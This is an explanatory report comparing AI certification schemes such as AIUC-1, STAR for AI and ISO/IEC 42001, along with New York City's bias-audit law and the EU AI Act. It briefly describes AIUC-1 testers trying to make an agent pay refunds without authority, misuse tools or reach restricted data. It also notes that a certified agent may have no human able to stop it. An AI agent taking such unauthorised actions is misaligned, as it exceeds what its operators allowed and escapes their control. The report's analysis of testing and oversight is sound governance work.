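CertifAIEd is IEEE's certification programme for AI products. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Assessors trained and authorised by IEEE compare evidence about a product with the relevant criteria. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a CertifAIEd mark therefore applies to a product, although much of the evidence is still documents. IEEE writes the criteria, authorises the assessors and earns money from the programme, so it combines roles that ISO leaves to separate organisations.

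### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, combines even more roles. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, meaning software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as sending emails or paying refunds. In an interview with Fortune (2025), its co-founder Rune Kvist compared the scheme to car insurance. Companies whose agents pass the audit could get better insurance terms, just as drivers pay less if their cars have airbags. He argued that this would improve safety faster than government rules, which are hard to get right, or AI developers' voluntary promises.

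The release of 15 July 2026 contains 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators), says that external auditors accredited by AIUC assess the company's controls, and that AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate.

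The submission gives the example of an agent that might pay a refund without authority. The company shows the auditor the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the limits on each transaction and the logs of what the agent did. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions and reach restricted data. The report records the criterion for passing, the findings, any repairs and the retest. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could look at the same records but would not have to test the agent in this way.

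Five of the requirements call for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months. The tests cover harmful outputs (including bias), answers outside the agent's purpose, risks defined by customers, invented information and misuse of tools. Testing this often suits frequently changing software much better than an annual visit does, but none of the 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate. AIUC also sorts the controls under each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays", words that ISO reserves for recommendations and permissions. Readers have to consult AIUC's online registry to find out which controls are mandatory.

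ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to obtain insurance backed by an AIUC-1 certificate, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If an agent withstood 5,000 independent attacks, its true failure rate for attacks of that kind would probably be below 3/5,000, or 0.06%. That would be strong evidence, but a buyer needs to see the number of failures as well as attempts.

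AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies taking payment from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives AIUC a reason to certify carefully, because it loses money if it certifies a bad agent and then has to pay a claim.

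Their reply holds only under certain conditions. Let m be the profit from passing a doubtful client, Δp the resulting rise in the probability of a claim, L the size of the claim and s the share of the loss that AIUC bears itself. Leniency pays when

m > s × Δp × L.

If leniency earns AIUC a $50,000 profit from a client but raises the chance of a $2 million claim by three percentage points, the expected loss is $60,000. AIUC should refuse the client if it bears the whole loss, but if it passes 80% to other insurers, its share is only $12,000, which is less than the profit. The argument also covers only harms that lead to claims. An older applicant who never finds out why a tool rejected her will not make a claim, so insurance gives AIUC little reason to look for that fault.

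Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which of its agents to certify. Pinfold's scoring tool might not count as an agent today, but the case for counting it would be stronger if it also emailed the applicants it had chosen. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

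### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance runs a programme for AI services that builds partly on ISO/IEC 42001. The programme is based on the AI Controls Matrix, a set of mainly security-related controls that the alliance developed from an older set for cloud computing. The alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about how it implements the controls and can pay for software to check its answers, but no outsider audits them. Level 2 requires an independent assessment. The alliance publishes listings for both levels in a public registry, so buyers don't have to ask for them.

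Level 2 has changed since its launch on 20 November 2025, when Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first companies to reach it. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, a company at launch needed an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automated score for its answers. Outside auditors examined the management system, while software scored the answers about AI security. Companies can now reach Level 2 without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by extending an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. For companies that use the ISO/IEC 42001 route, the alliance now describes the extra controls as "implemented and assessed".

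The first change makes the badge harder to interpret. Two companies with the same Level 2 badge may have had quite different audits, so a buyer has to look up which route each one took. The second change makes the badge stronger.

### Singapore, Canada and China

Singapore's AI Verify is mainly a testing kit. The government launched it as a pilot in 2022 and released the software through a new AI Verify Foundation in 2023. A company answers questions about its processes, grouped under eleven principles, and supports its answers with documents. It can also run technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness on its own computers, so it does not have to share its model. The kit produces a report but does not set a pass mark. The original tests suit models that make predictions from tables or images, and the foundation has since added a separate tool, Project Moonshot, for language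 models.

AI Verify gives a buyer measurements of a particular system, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not. But companies usually run the tests themselves and can choose whether to share the results. Singapore has begun to address this by pairing companies that use generative AI with specialist outside testers.

Canada's CAN/DGSI 101:2025, published by the Digital Governance Standards Institute, sets minimum requirements for the ethical design and use of AI in small and medium organisations, typically those with fewer than 500 employees. Pinfold, with 40 employees, is the kind of company it is meant for. A firm that small, with a single compliance manager, may struggle to carry out the internal audits and management reviews and maintain the Statement of Applicability that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The Canadian standard is less demanding, but it is also less recognised abroad.

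China has adopted the text of ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as GB/T 45081-2024. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, and "GB" alone marks a mandatory one. A separate Chinese standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers the security of generative AI services. Unlike the standards above, it comes from a tradition of setting numerical limits. It builds on a 2024 technical document that required providers to draw at least 1,000 test questions at random and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Models also had to refuse at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a list of harmless ones.

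Unlike the DNA software standard, such limits make failure possible. They are not very precise, since a model that answers acceptably 89% of the time would still pass a 1,000-question test about one time in six. They also depend on who decides what is acceptable. China's list of unacceptable content includes discrimination by age, which many countries would also reject, and violations of "core socialist values", which most would not recognise as a safety problem. The test also covers only what a model writes, so a CV-screening tool could write nothing offensive and still give older applicants lower scores.

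### The comparison

| Standard or scheme | What it examines | Requirements or guidance | Who checks | Who wrote it | Technical thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | Requirements | A certification body, accredited or not | National bodies through ISO and IEC | None, the organisation sets its own |
| NIST AI RMF | Risk management in an organisation and its systems | Guidance | Nobody, unless the user arranges it | A US agency, after public consultation | None |
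| IEEE 7000 | The design process for a product | Requirements | The company, or an assessor it chooses | An IEEE working group | None |
| CertifAIEd | An AI product | Requirements | Assessors authorised by IEEE | IEEE | No general performance limit |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | Requirements, some optional | Auditors accredited by AIUC, with tests by AIUC | AIUC, with industry security leaders | Test frequency, but no failure rate in the requirements |
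| STAR for AI | The security controls of an AI service | Requirements | The company at Level 1, an independent assessor at Level 2 | The Cloud Security Alliance | No general performance limit |
| AI Verify | An AI system and the processes behind it | Guidance and test software | Usually the company | Singapore's government and a foundation | Measurements, but no pass mark |
| CAN/DGSI 101 | How a smaller organisation designs and uses AI | Requirements | The company, or an assessor it chooses | A Canadian standards institute | No general performance limit |
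| GB/T 45654 | A generative AI service, including its training data | Requirements, formally voluntary | The provider or an outside assessor | A Chinese national committee | Yes, building on numerical limits from 2024 |

### What gets lost in a crosswalk

A company that faces several of these documents will probably use a *crosswalk*, a table that matches the requirements of one with those of another. Crosswalks save work because the same material can often meet more than one requirement. Pinfold, for example, needs only one inventory of its AI systems, even if several standards require one. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched STAR for AI with a crosswalk from its controls to ISO/IEC 42001. Singapore and the United States jointly produced one between AI Verify and NIST's framework in 2023.

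NIST's own crosswalk shows the danger of treating paired items as equivalent. It pairs the framework's recommendation on evaluating bias with the two ISO/IEC 42001 controls on impact assessment, which Pinfold could meet without testing whether its tool favours younger applicants. A compliance manager who ticks the NIST row because Pinfold has the ISO certificate may therefore miss that nobody has run the test. Ticking the ISO row because the data scientist has run a test could also be a mistake, since Pinfold may not have considered how rejection affects a 58-year-old. The ISO controls also bind a certified company that has listed them as necessary, and an auditor may ask to see the result, whereas nobody checks whether a company has achieved NIST's outcome.

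AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board includes another mapping, from the board's proposed practices for financial firms to the controls in AIUC-1. The row for human oversight lists a system that flags risky outputs for review, a way to intervene, human review workflows, human approval before an agent uses sensitive tools, and records of the agent's actions. AIUC describes every item except the records as optional or supplemental, either in that row or elsewhere in the document. A certified agent might therefore have a complete log of its actions but nobody able to stop it. AIUC does say the mapping is illustrative, but a bank that copied the row into its own compliance file could easily drop that qualification.

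Dhiman identifies three differences that no crosswalk can remove: legal status, what is examined, and how risk is understood. NIST treats risk as something to measure in context and reassess, while the EU's AI Act mostly assigns it in advance from a list of uses. Pinfold could measure a low risk and still be on the list. A better crosswalk would add columns for who is bound, what evidence is needed and whether the item is optional. It would also need regular updates, since NIST's crosswalk covers version 1.0 of its framework, which the agency is now rewriting.

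### Where the schemes compete and where they fit together

Many of these documents can be used together. ISO/IEC 42001 requires Pinfold to have a process for assessing risk but doesn't specify the method, so Pinfold can use NIST's four functions. It can also use IEEE 7000 to work out what applicants care about, and run AI Verify's tests to see whether the controls work. The ISO auditor then checks that Pinfold did what it had planned. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is also one of the entry routes to STAR for AI.

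AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 also examine different things. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both because AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system around it. Schellman, the first certification body ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 and later AIUC-1's first auditor, calls them complementary. Schellman has a commercial interest in that view because it sells audits for both, but the texts of the standards support it.

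ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 do compete for money. A small supplier with a fixed audit budget may be able to afford only one certificate a year, and will choose the one its largest customer asks for. Certification bodies have less reason to care which one a supplier chooses, and BSI sells both. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page offers the audit of operational controls for AIUC-1 and lists accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 by three national bodies among the reasons to choose BSI. This accreditation is evidence of BSI's competence in a related field, but it does not mean that those bodies oversee its AIUC-1 work, for which AIUC accredits the auditors.

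Competition for buyers' trust can lead to bolder claims. The same page says certification helps organisations show that their agents are safe, secure and reliable enough for real use. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety, and that certificates should never replace a bank's own judgement. What AIUC told the Board is more accurate, but a customer is more likely to read the sales page.

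Issuers of AI standards also compete for government endorsement, because a public tender that names their document can be worth more to them than years of marketing. NIST's framework carries the authority of a federal agency, and according to Dhiman, US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat it as an expected baseline even though it is voluntary. Singapore's government backs AI Verify, and ISO/IEC 42001 gains standing each time a country adopts its text. AIUC-1 has no such backing, so it depends more on buyers and insurers.

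### Who writes the standards

Engineers, security managers, consultants and civil servants write most of these texts. ISO committees work through national delegations, whose experts are mostly volunteers whose employers pay for their time and travel. A large developer can send someone to every meeting for three years, but Pinfold cannot spare its compliance manager for a week, and a charity for older jobseekers may not know that the committee exists.

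NIST consulted more widely. Before publishing the framework, it held three large workshops, issued a formal request for information, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. Anyone could respond without joining a delegation, but responding took expertise and time, and NIST decided what to do with the comments. The later order to delete certain subjects also shows that open consultation does not stop a government from ordering changes to a text it owns.

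AIUC-1 came from a consortium of more than 60 enterprise security leaders, according to Schellman's chief executive. These leaders buy AI agents or have to defend their companies against them, which helps explain why the standard covers leaked data and stolen credentials in detail. It lists bias among harmful outputs, along with offensive content and deception. Large technology companies are prominent in the AI Verify Foundation, whose first premier members included Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce.

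The people most often missing from standards committees are those affected by AI systems, including job applicants, patients, benefit claimants, and the workers who have to use them. Small companies and poorer countries also have little representation. Consumer groups and trade unions sit on some committees but have few experts to cover many meetings. These gaps affect the standards' content as well as their legitimacy. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies keep their impact assessments private, which a job applicant rejected by a CV filter would probably have questioned.

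Access to the finished text also differs. Anyone can read NIST's framework or AIUC-1's requirements for free, but ISO sells ISO/IEC 42001, so an applicant who wants to know what Pinfold's certificate required would have to buy the standard.

### One standard or several

The strongest practical reason for convergence is that it would reduce duplicated work. Matching each of the nine entries in the table with every other would take 36 crosswalks (9 × 8 / 2), but only eight would be needed if they all used ISO/IEC 42001 as a common reference. Pinfold could then answer a question about staff training once instead of in several formats. Smaller suppliers would gain most because they have the fewest people to fill in forms.

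A common standard also makes mutual recognition possible. Under agreements between accreditation bodies, a customer in Japan can rely on an audit in Italy because auditors in both countries work to the same text under similar supervision. A private scheme has to build that trust by itself. China and India decided to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, which suggests that even countries with their own AI policies see some value in a shared management standard.

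Mapping standards to each other through a common reference still loses some of their content. If each mapping kept 80% of a requirement's content, going from AIUC-1 to AI Verify through ISO/IEC 42001 would keep about 64% (0.8 × 0.8). A direct mapping would probably keep more, since AIUC-1 and AI Verify both involve testing. A single document also could not easily cover a company's management, a product's design, an agent's behaviour and a chatbot's answers without becoming either enormous or vague.

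Another argument for having several standards is that some can be updated faster than others. ISO/IEC 42001 has had a single edition since December 2023, while AIUC has already merged or retired some of AIUC-1's requirements and published its latest release in July 2026. Faster updates are an advantage for agents, whose abilities change within months. However, two AIUC-1 certificates from different quarters may be based on different versions of the standard, so buyers need to check which version was used.

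Competing standards can also limit capture by large firms, as their supporters hope. A company that dominated the only AI standard could shape the rules for everyone, whereas critics of one competing scheme can turn to another. But a small scheme can be easier to capture than a large committee in which dozens of countries vote, and AIUC-1 belongs to a company that profits from it. Competing schemes may also attract suppliers by being lenient. AIUC itself warns of the opposite danger, that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods could produce "correlated false confidence", as when banks that all use the same tests miss the same faults.

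A single standard therefore makes much more sense for management systems than for tests. Companies differ less in how they should assign responsibility or record incidents than in what their AI does, and a second international management standard would add paperwork without revealing many new faults. Several competing ways to test an agent could find faults that any one would miss, if testers report the version, the method, the number of attempts and the number of failures in a common form. Pinfold could then publish the results for one version of its tool, and an ISO auditor, an insurer and an employer could each apply a different limit to the same numbers.

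## Audits and standards in law

An employer that uses Pinfold's tool to fill jobs in New York City must have it audited every year, regardless of any certificates Pinfold holds. In the city's law, "audit" has a narrower meaning than an examination against stated criteria, and other laws use the word in their own ways. Laws also determine whether following a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company with a regulator or in court.

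### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers and employment agencies to use certain automated tools to assess applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation the audit requires. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's *impact ratio* by dividing the share of that group the tool selected by the highest share selected from any group.

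Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 15/20, or 0.75. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for seven categories of race and ethnicity and for each combination of race and sex. In the rule's example, this produces 23 ratios.

The law sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, confirms that the law requires no particular action in response to the results. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75, below the four-fifths rule of thumb, can keep using it, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Since nobody has to compare the ratio with a limit, the law's "bias audit" is really a technical evaluation that the employer must publish.

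The employer must post on its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, the size, rate and ratio of each group, the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, and the date it started using the tool. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. These duties fall on the employer, not Pinfold, though Pinfold may commission an audit that its customers share. The auditor needs no licence or approval, but cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the supplier.

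Pinfold's tool scores CVs, and the rule uses a different calculation for scoring tools. The auditor finds the median score and compares the share of each group that scored above it. Suppose 510 of the 1,000 men and 390 of the 800 women did so. The rates are 51% and 48.75%, which gives a ratio of 0.96. Suppose the employer then interviews only the top 320 applicants, who are the 200 men and 120 women from the earlier example. The ratio of the interview rates is still 0.75, but the employer only has to publish the 0.96.

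The audit would also miss Pinfold's age problem, because the law covers only race, ethnicity and sex. Another problem is that a single selection can change a small group's ratio considerably. In the rule's example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them the lowest ratio, 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the employer must still publish the group's size and rate, with the auditor's reason for the omission.

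### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites for these audits in the autumn of 2023. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly ones that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of the 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

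The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided that the law does not cover the way they use one. The researchers call a missing audit *null compliance* because an outsider cannot tell whether it is lawful.

Employers have a lot of room to decide that they are not covered. The rule applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives Pinfold's score 40% of the weight, and experience and education 30% each, is covered. If it instead gave the score and experience 40% each and education 20%, it probably would not be. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

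A covered employer may still prefer not to publish. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer more than that. In a companion study, auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market fell below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. This is consistent with employers withholding bad results, though the researchers acknowledge that their data cannot prove it.

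In a later study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier sample, in which 2.3% of ratios were low, because each audit contains many ratios. If every audit had 23 ratios, each with an independent 2.3% chance of being low, 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

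The bigger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Let s be the number of people selected from a group, n the number of applicants known to belong to it, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all of the unknown applicants belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

If 200 more people had applied in the earlier example without stating their sex, the rate for women could be anywhere from 12% to 32%, and their impact ratio from 0.6 to 1.6. If unknown applicants could be distributed in any way, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure would be 28%. DCWP doesn't allow employers to fill the gap by inferring people's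 race or sex from other details.

Some audits had more basic flaws. The rule allows made-up "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and one auditor produced the tool's scores with a random number generator. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the rule's definition. The law also requires the date the employer started using the tool, but 86% of the audits omitted it.

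### How the city enforced the law

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The very small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

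DCWP had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted the results. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. Both reviews therefore covered only some of the employers that had at least tried to comply, and none that had published no audit.

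DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It denied that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that it has this power but rarely uses it, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and would benefit from tougher enforcement. If the Comptroller is right, DCWP could investigate much more without a new law.

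Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will be more aggressive in general under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in early 2026 and came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for enforcement. Even perfect enforcement would only get more ratios published, since the law requires nothing further.

### The EU AI Act

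*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) contrasts the New York law with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to be audited for compliance with the act itself. Auditors under the EU act have to reach a conclusion about compliance, while those under the New York law only have to do calculations. For *high-risk* systems, the EU's AI Act relies instead on conformity assessment, much of which companies carry out themselves.

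Software that filters job applications is on the act's list of high-risk uses, so Pinfold will have to meet the high-risk requirements if it sells its tool in the EU. Some of these apply to the tool itself, including its data, accuracy, human oversight and security. Article 17 also requires the company to have a *quality management system*, with written procedures for designing and testing the tool, managing data, monitoring the tool after sale, reporting serious incidents to the authorities and assigning responsibility. A company of 40 people can do this on a smaller scale than a large one. These requirements were to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

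Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | The provider, by *internal control* |
| Biometric systems, including emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards. Otherwise a *notified body* |
| AI in products such as toys and lifts | Whoever assesses the product under existing law, in some cases a notified body |

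Under internal control, Pinfold checks its own quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for the tool. It also confirms that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE marking. In ISO's terms this is a first-party declaration, so the CE marking on a CV-screening tool does not show that an outsider has examined it. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity. It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, may carry out tests, and returns for periodic audits.

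An outside auditor therefore calculates a few ratios for a tool used on applicants in New York, while the company that sells the tool examines it far more broadly if it is used on applicants in Paris. Neither law requires an outsider to conclude whether the tool is fair.

The table also shows that the need for a notified body can depend on whether harmonised standards exist. Autischer and colleagues, who assessed an art installation's emotion recogniser themselves, note that the act classes such systems as high-risk. If a company put that system on the market once the duties apply, and there were still no harmonised standards to follow, it would have to go to a notified body.

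### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity

Under Article 40, a provider that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The presumption applies only if the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to produce the standard and has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

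The formal reason that ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity is that the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act. The European edition of March 2026 does not change that, because the European standards bodies can adopt an international standard without the Commission citing it.

ISO/IEC 42001 also differs in substance from the AI Act. The standard lets a company choose which parts of its business to include and, within the law, which risks to accept. The Act applies to every high-risk system a company puts on the EU market, and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights whether or not they threaten the company's objectives. If Pinfold left its European business out of the scope, it could hold a valid certificate without any procedure for reporting a serious incident to a European authority.

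*Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) concludes that ISO/IEC 42001 covers essential parts of the act's requirements, but not all of them. It proposes that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security write a national standard based on ISO/IEC 42001 that adds the missing requirements and more concrete technical controls. This could help German companies prepare, but a national standard would not create the presumption of conformity either.

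CEN and CENELEC are filling the gap with prEN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. They wrote it to match Article 17, so it covers things there is little reason to include in a general management standard, such as a strategy for complying with the act, monitoring after sale and dealing with the authorities. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could reuse much of its work on document control, training and internal audits.

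CEN and CENELEC opened the draft for public comment in October 2025, making it the first AI Act standard to reach that stage. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The "pr" in the draft's name marks it as a draft, which gives no presumption of conformity. A finished standard gives that presumption only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, so a supplier that claims it should be able to point to the entry.

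### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the one Pinfold licenses. Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must evaluate them and reduce the risks. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but most large developers have signed at least its chapter on safety and security.

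Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own tests, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception made sense when few organisations could do the work, but it also weakens the incentive to find an evaluator.

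The code requires a technical evaluation of a model, which is narrower than an audit of the company. An evaluator could meet this requirement by testing for dangerous capabilities without asking who may overrule the safety team. Such an evaluation would cover part of the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels, the usual scale for frontier developers. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties behind the code since 2 August 2026.

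### American state laws

Colorado went furthest in giving ISO/IEC 42001 legal weight. Its 2024 AI statute required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company accused of a violation had a defence if it had found and corrected the problem itself, for example through red-teaming, and otherwise complied with both NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. The defence did not require a certificate, which would have been useful but not conclusive evidence of compliance.

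That defence never came into use. The legislature postponed the statute to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations and human review of decisions. It drops the duty of care and also appears to drop the credit for following ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework. A supplier that still advertises its certificate as a defence in Colorado is probably relying on the old text.

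Texas has kept a similar provision. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to companies that discover a violation themselves while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly qualify as such a framework, although the law does not name it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Their reports on new models must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an audit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York State's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Bills in Illinois go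 further and would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

SB 53 still lets outsiders check developers against their published commitments. If a developer commits to independent testing, a later audit can use that commitment as a criterion, and California can penalise the developer for breaking it. But a developer that promises little is less likely to fail such an audit or be penalised, much as a company with a lenient risk limit can pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit more easily.

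### Whether a standard should count as legal proof

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Pinfold's compliance manager cannot tell from that word whether her tool is good enough, and two national authorities could give her different answers. A harmonised standard could specify what she should measure and record. It would help small companies most, since they cannot afford a lawyer's opinion on every release. Following it is voluntary in principle, because a company can prove compliance another way.

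New York's experience supports this argument. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules do not say whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. The rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An agreed method would have prevented some of the errors that Gerchick and colleagues found, including the impossible ratios.

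Supporters also say that committees can update a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law. So far, experience with the AI Act doesn't support this. Autischer and colleagues report that the standards bodies missed the original deadline and that the Commission had to revise it. The lack of finished standards was then one of the main reasons for postponing the Act's high-risk duties.

The most serious objection is that some of the questions left to standards committees are political. Calculating a selection rate is a technical matter, but deciding how large a gap between older and younger applicants society should accept is political. If a committee answers that question, even if only by letting each company choose its own limit, it has decided part of what the law means. Job applicants and other people affected by AI systems rarely take part in the committees' work. The Commission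 provides a real safeguard because it can refuse to cite a bad standard, but it has to judge hundreds of pages of technical text under pressure to get the law working. Standards are also less voluntary in practice than they sound, since few small companies will pay to develop and defend their own method.

American legal defences can give standard-setters even more control. Colorado's 2024 statute referred to the latest version of NIST's framework, so the defence would have changed whenever NIST revised the framework. If the defence had survived, the White House's order to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework could have changed what counted as good practice under a state law against discrimination, without a vote in Colorado. Texas law also refers to the latest version of NIST's profile. A legislature can avoid this by naming a dated edition, but it then has to update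 the reference.

People also have to pay to read most standards, which ISO and the national members of CEN and CENELEC sell. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about standards for toys and chemicals, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission must therefore give people access to such standards on request. Standards bodies reply that sales fund their work and that the income would have to be replaced. That is a fair point, but governments could pay for the few standards that have legal effect, and it is hard to justify charging a rejected applicant to find out what the law required of the company that rejected her.

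As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The non-profit could write rules as quickly as the private sector and withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but the government would have to approve its rules. This would make it clearer who is answerable for the rules, although the government would need enough technical staff to assess them before approving them.

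Standards are a sensible way to settle methods, such as how to collect data, handle missing answers and document a test. Legislators or regulators should set the limits that decide how much harm is acceptable, or at least require companies to publish their own. New York wrote a formula into a public rule that anyone can read for free, but it set no limit, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

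## Whether any standard is the first global one

Publishers and journalists can give a standard prestige, often by calling it the world's first. ISO (2023) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the "world's first AI management system standard". In a help article, ISO makes the narrower claim that ISO/IEC 42001 was the first international standard to specify requirements for such a system. In July 2025 BSI made a similar claim for ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Parts of the press restated this as a claim that ISO/IEC 42006 was the first global standard for AI audits.

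### How BSI's claim grew

In a press release of 21 July, BSI (2025) accurately called ISO/IEC 42006 the "world's first international standard designed specifically for certifying bodies" that audit AI management systems independently. Later in the release, BSI called it the first international standard "dedicated to AI system certification", which is wrong because the standard concerns the certification of management systems, not of the AI systems themselves.

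Some reporters kept to the narrow claim. The Financial Times' *UK AI audit standard aims to crack down on ‘wild west’ operators* described the first international requirements for how assurance firms check companies against AI management standards. Others left out part of the claim. Poultney (2025), in *New AI Audit Standard Aims To Tame 'Wild West' Market*, described a standard for companies that audit AI systems, although it covers audits of AI management systems. CDP Institute's *Global AI Audit Standard Emerges from UK* credited BSI with the first global standard for AI audits, and City AM's headline, *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard*, made an equally broad claim.

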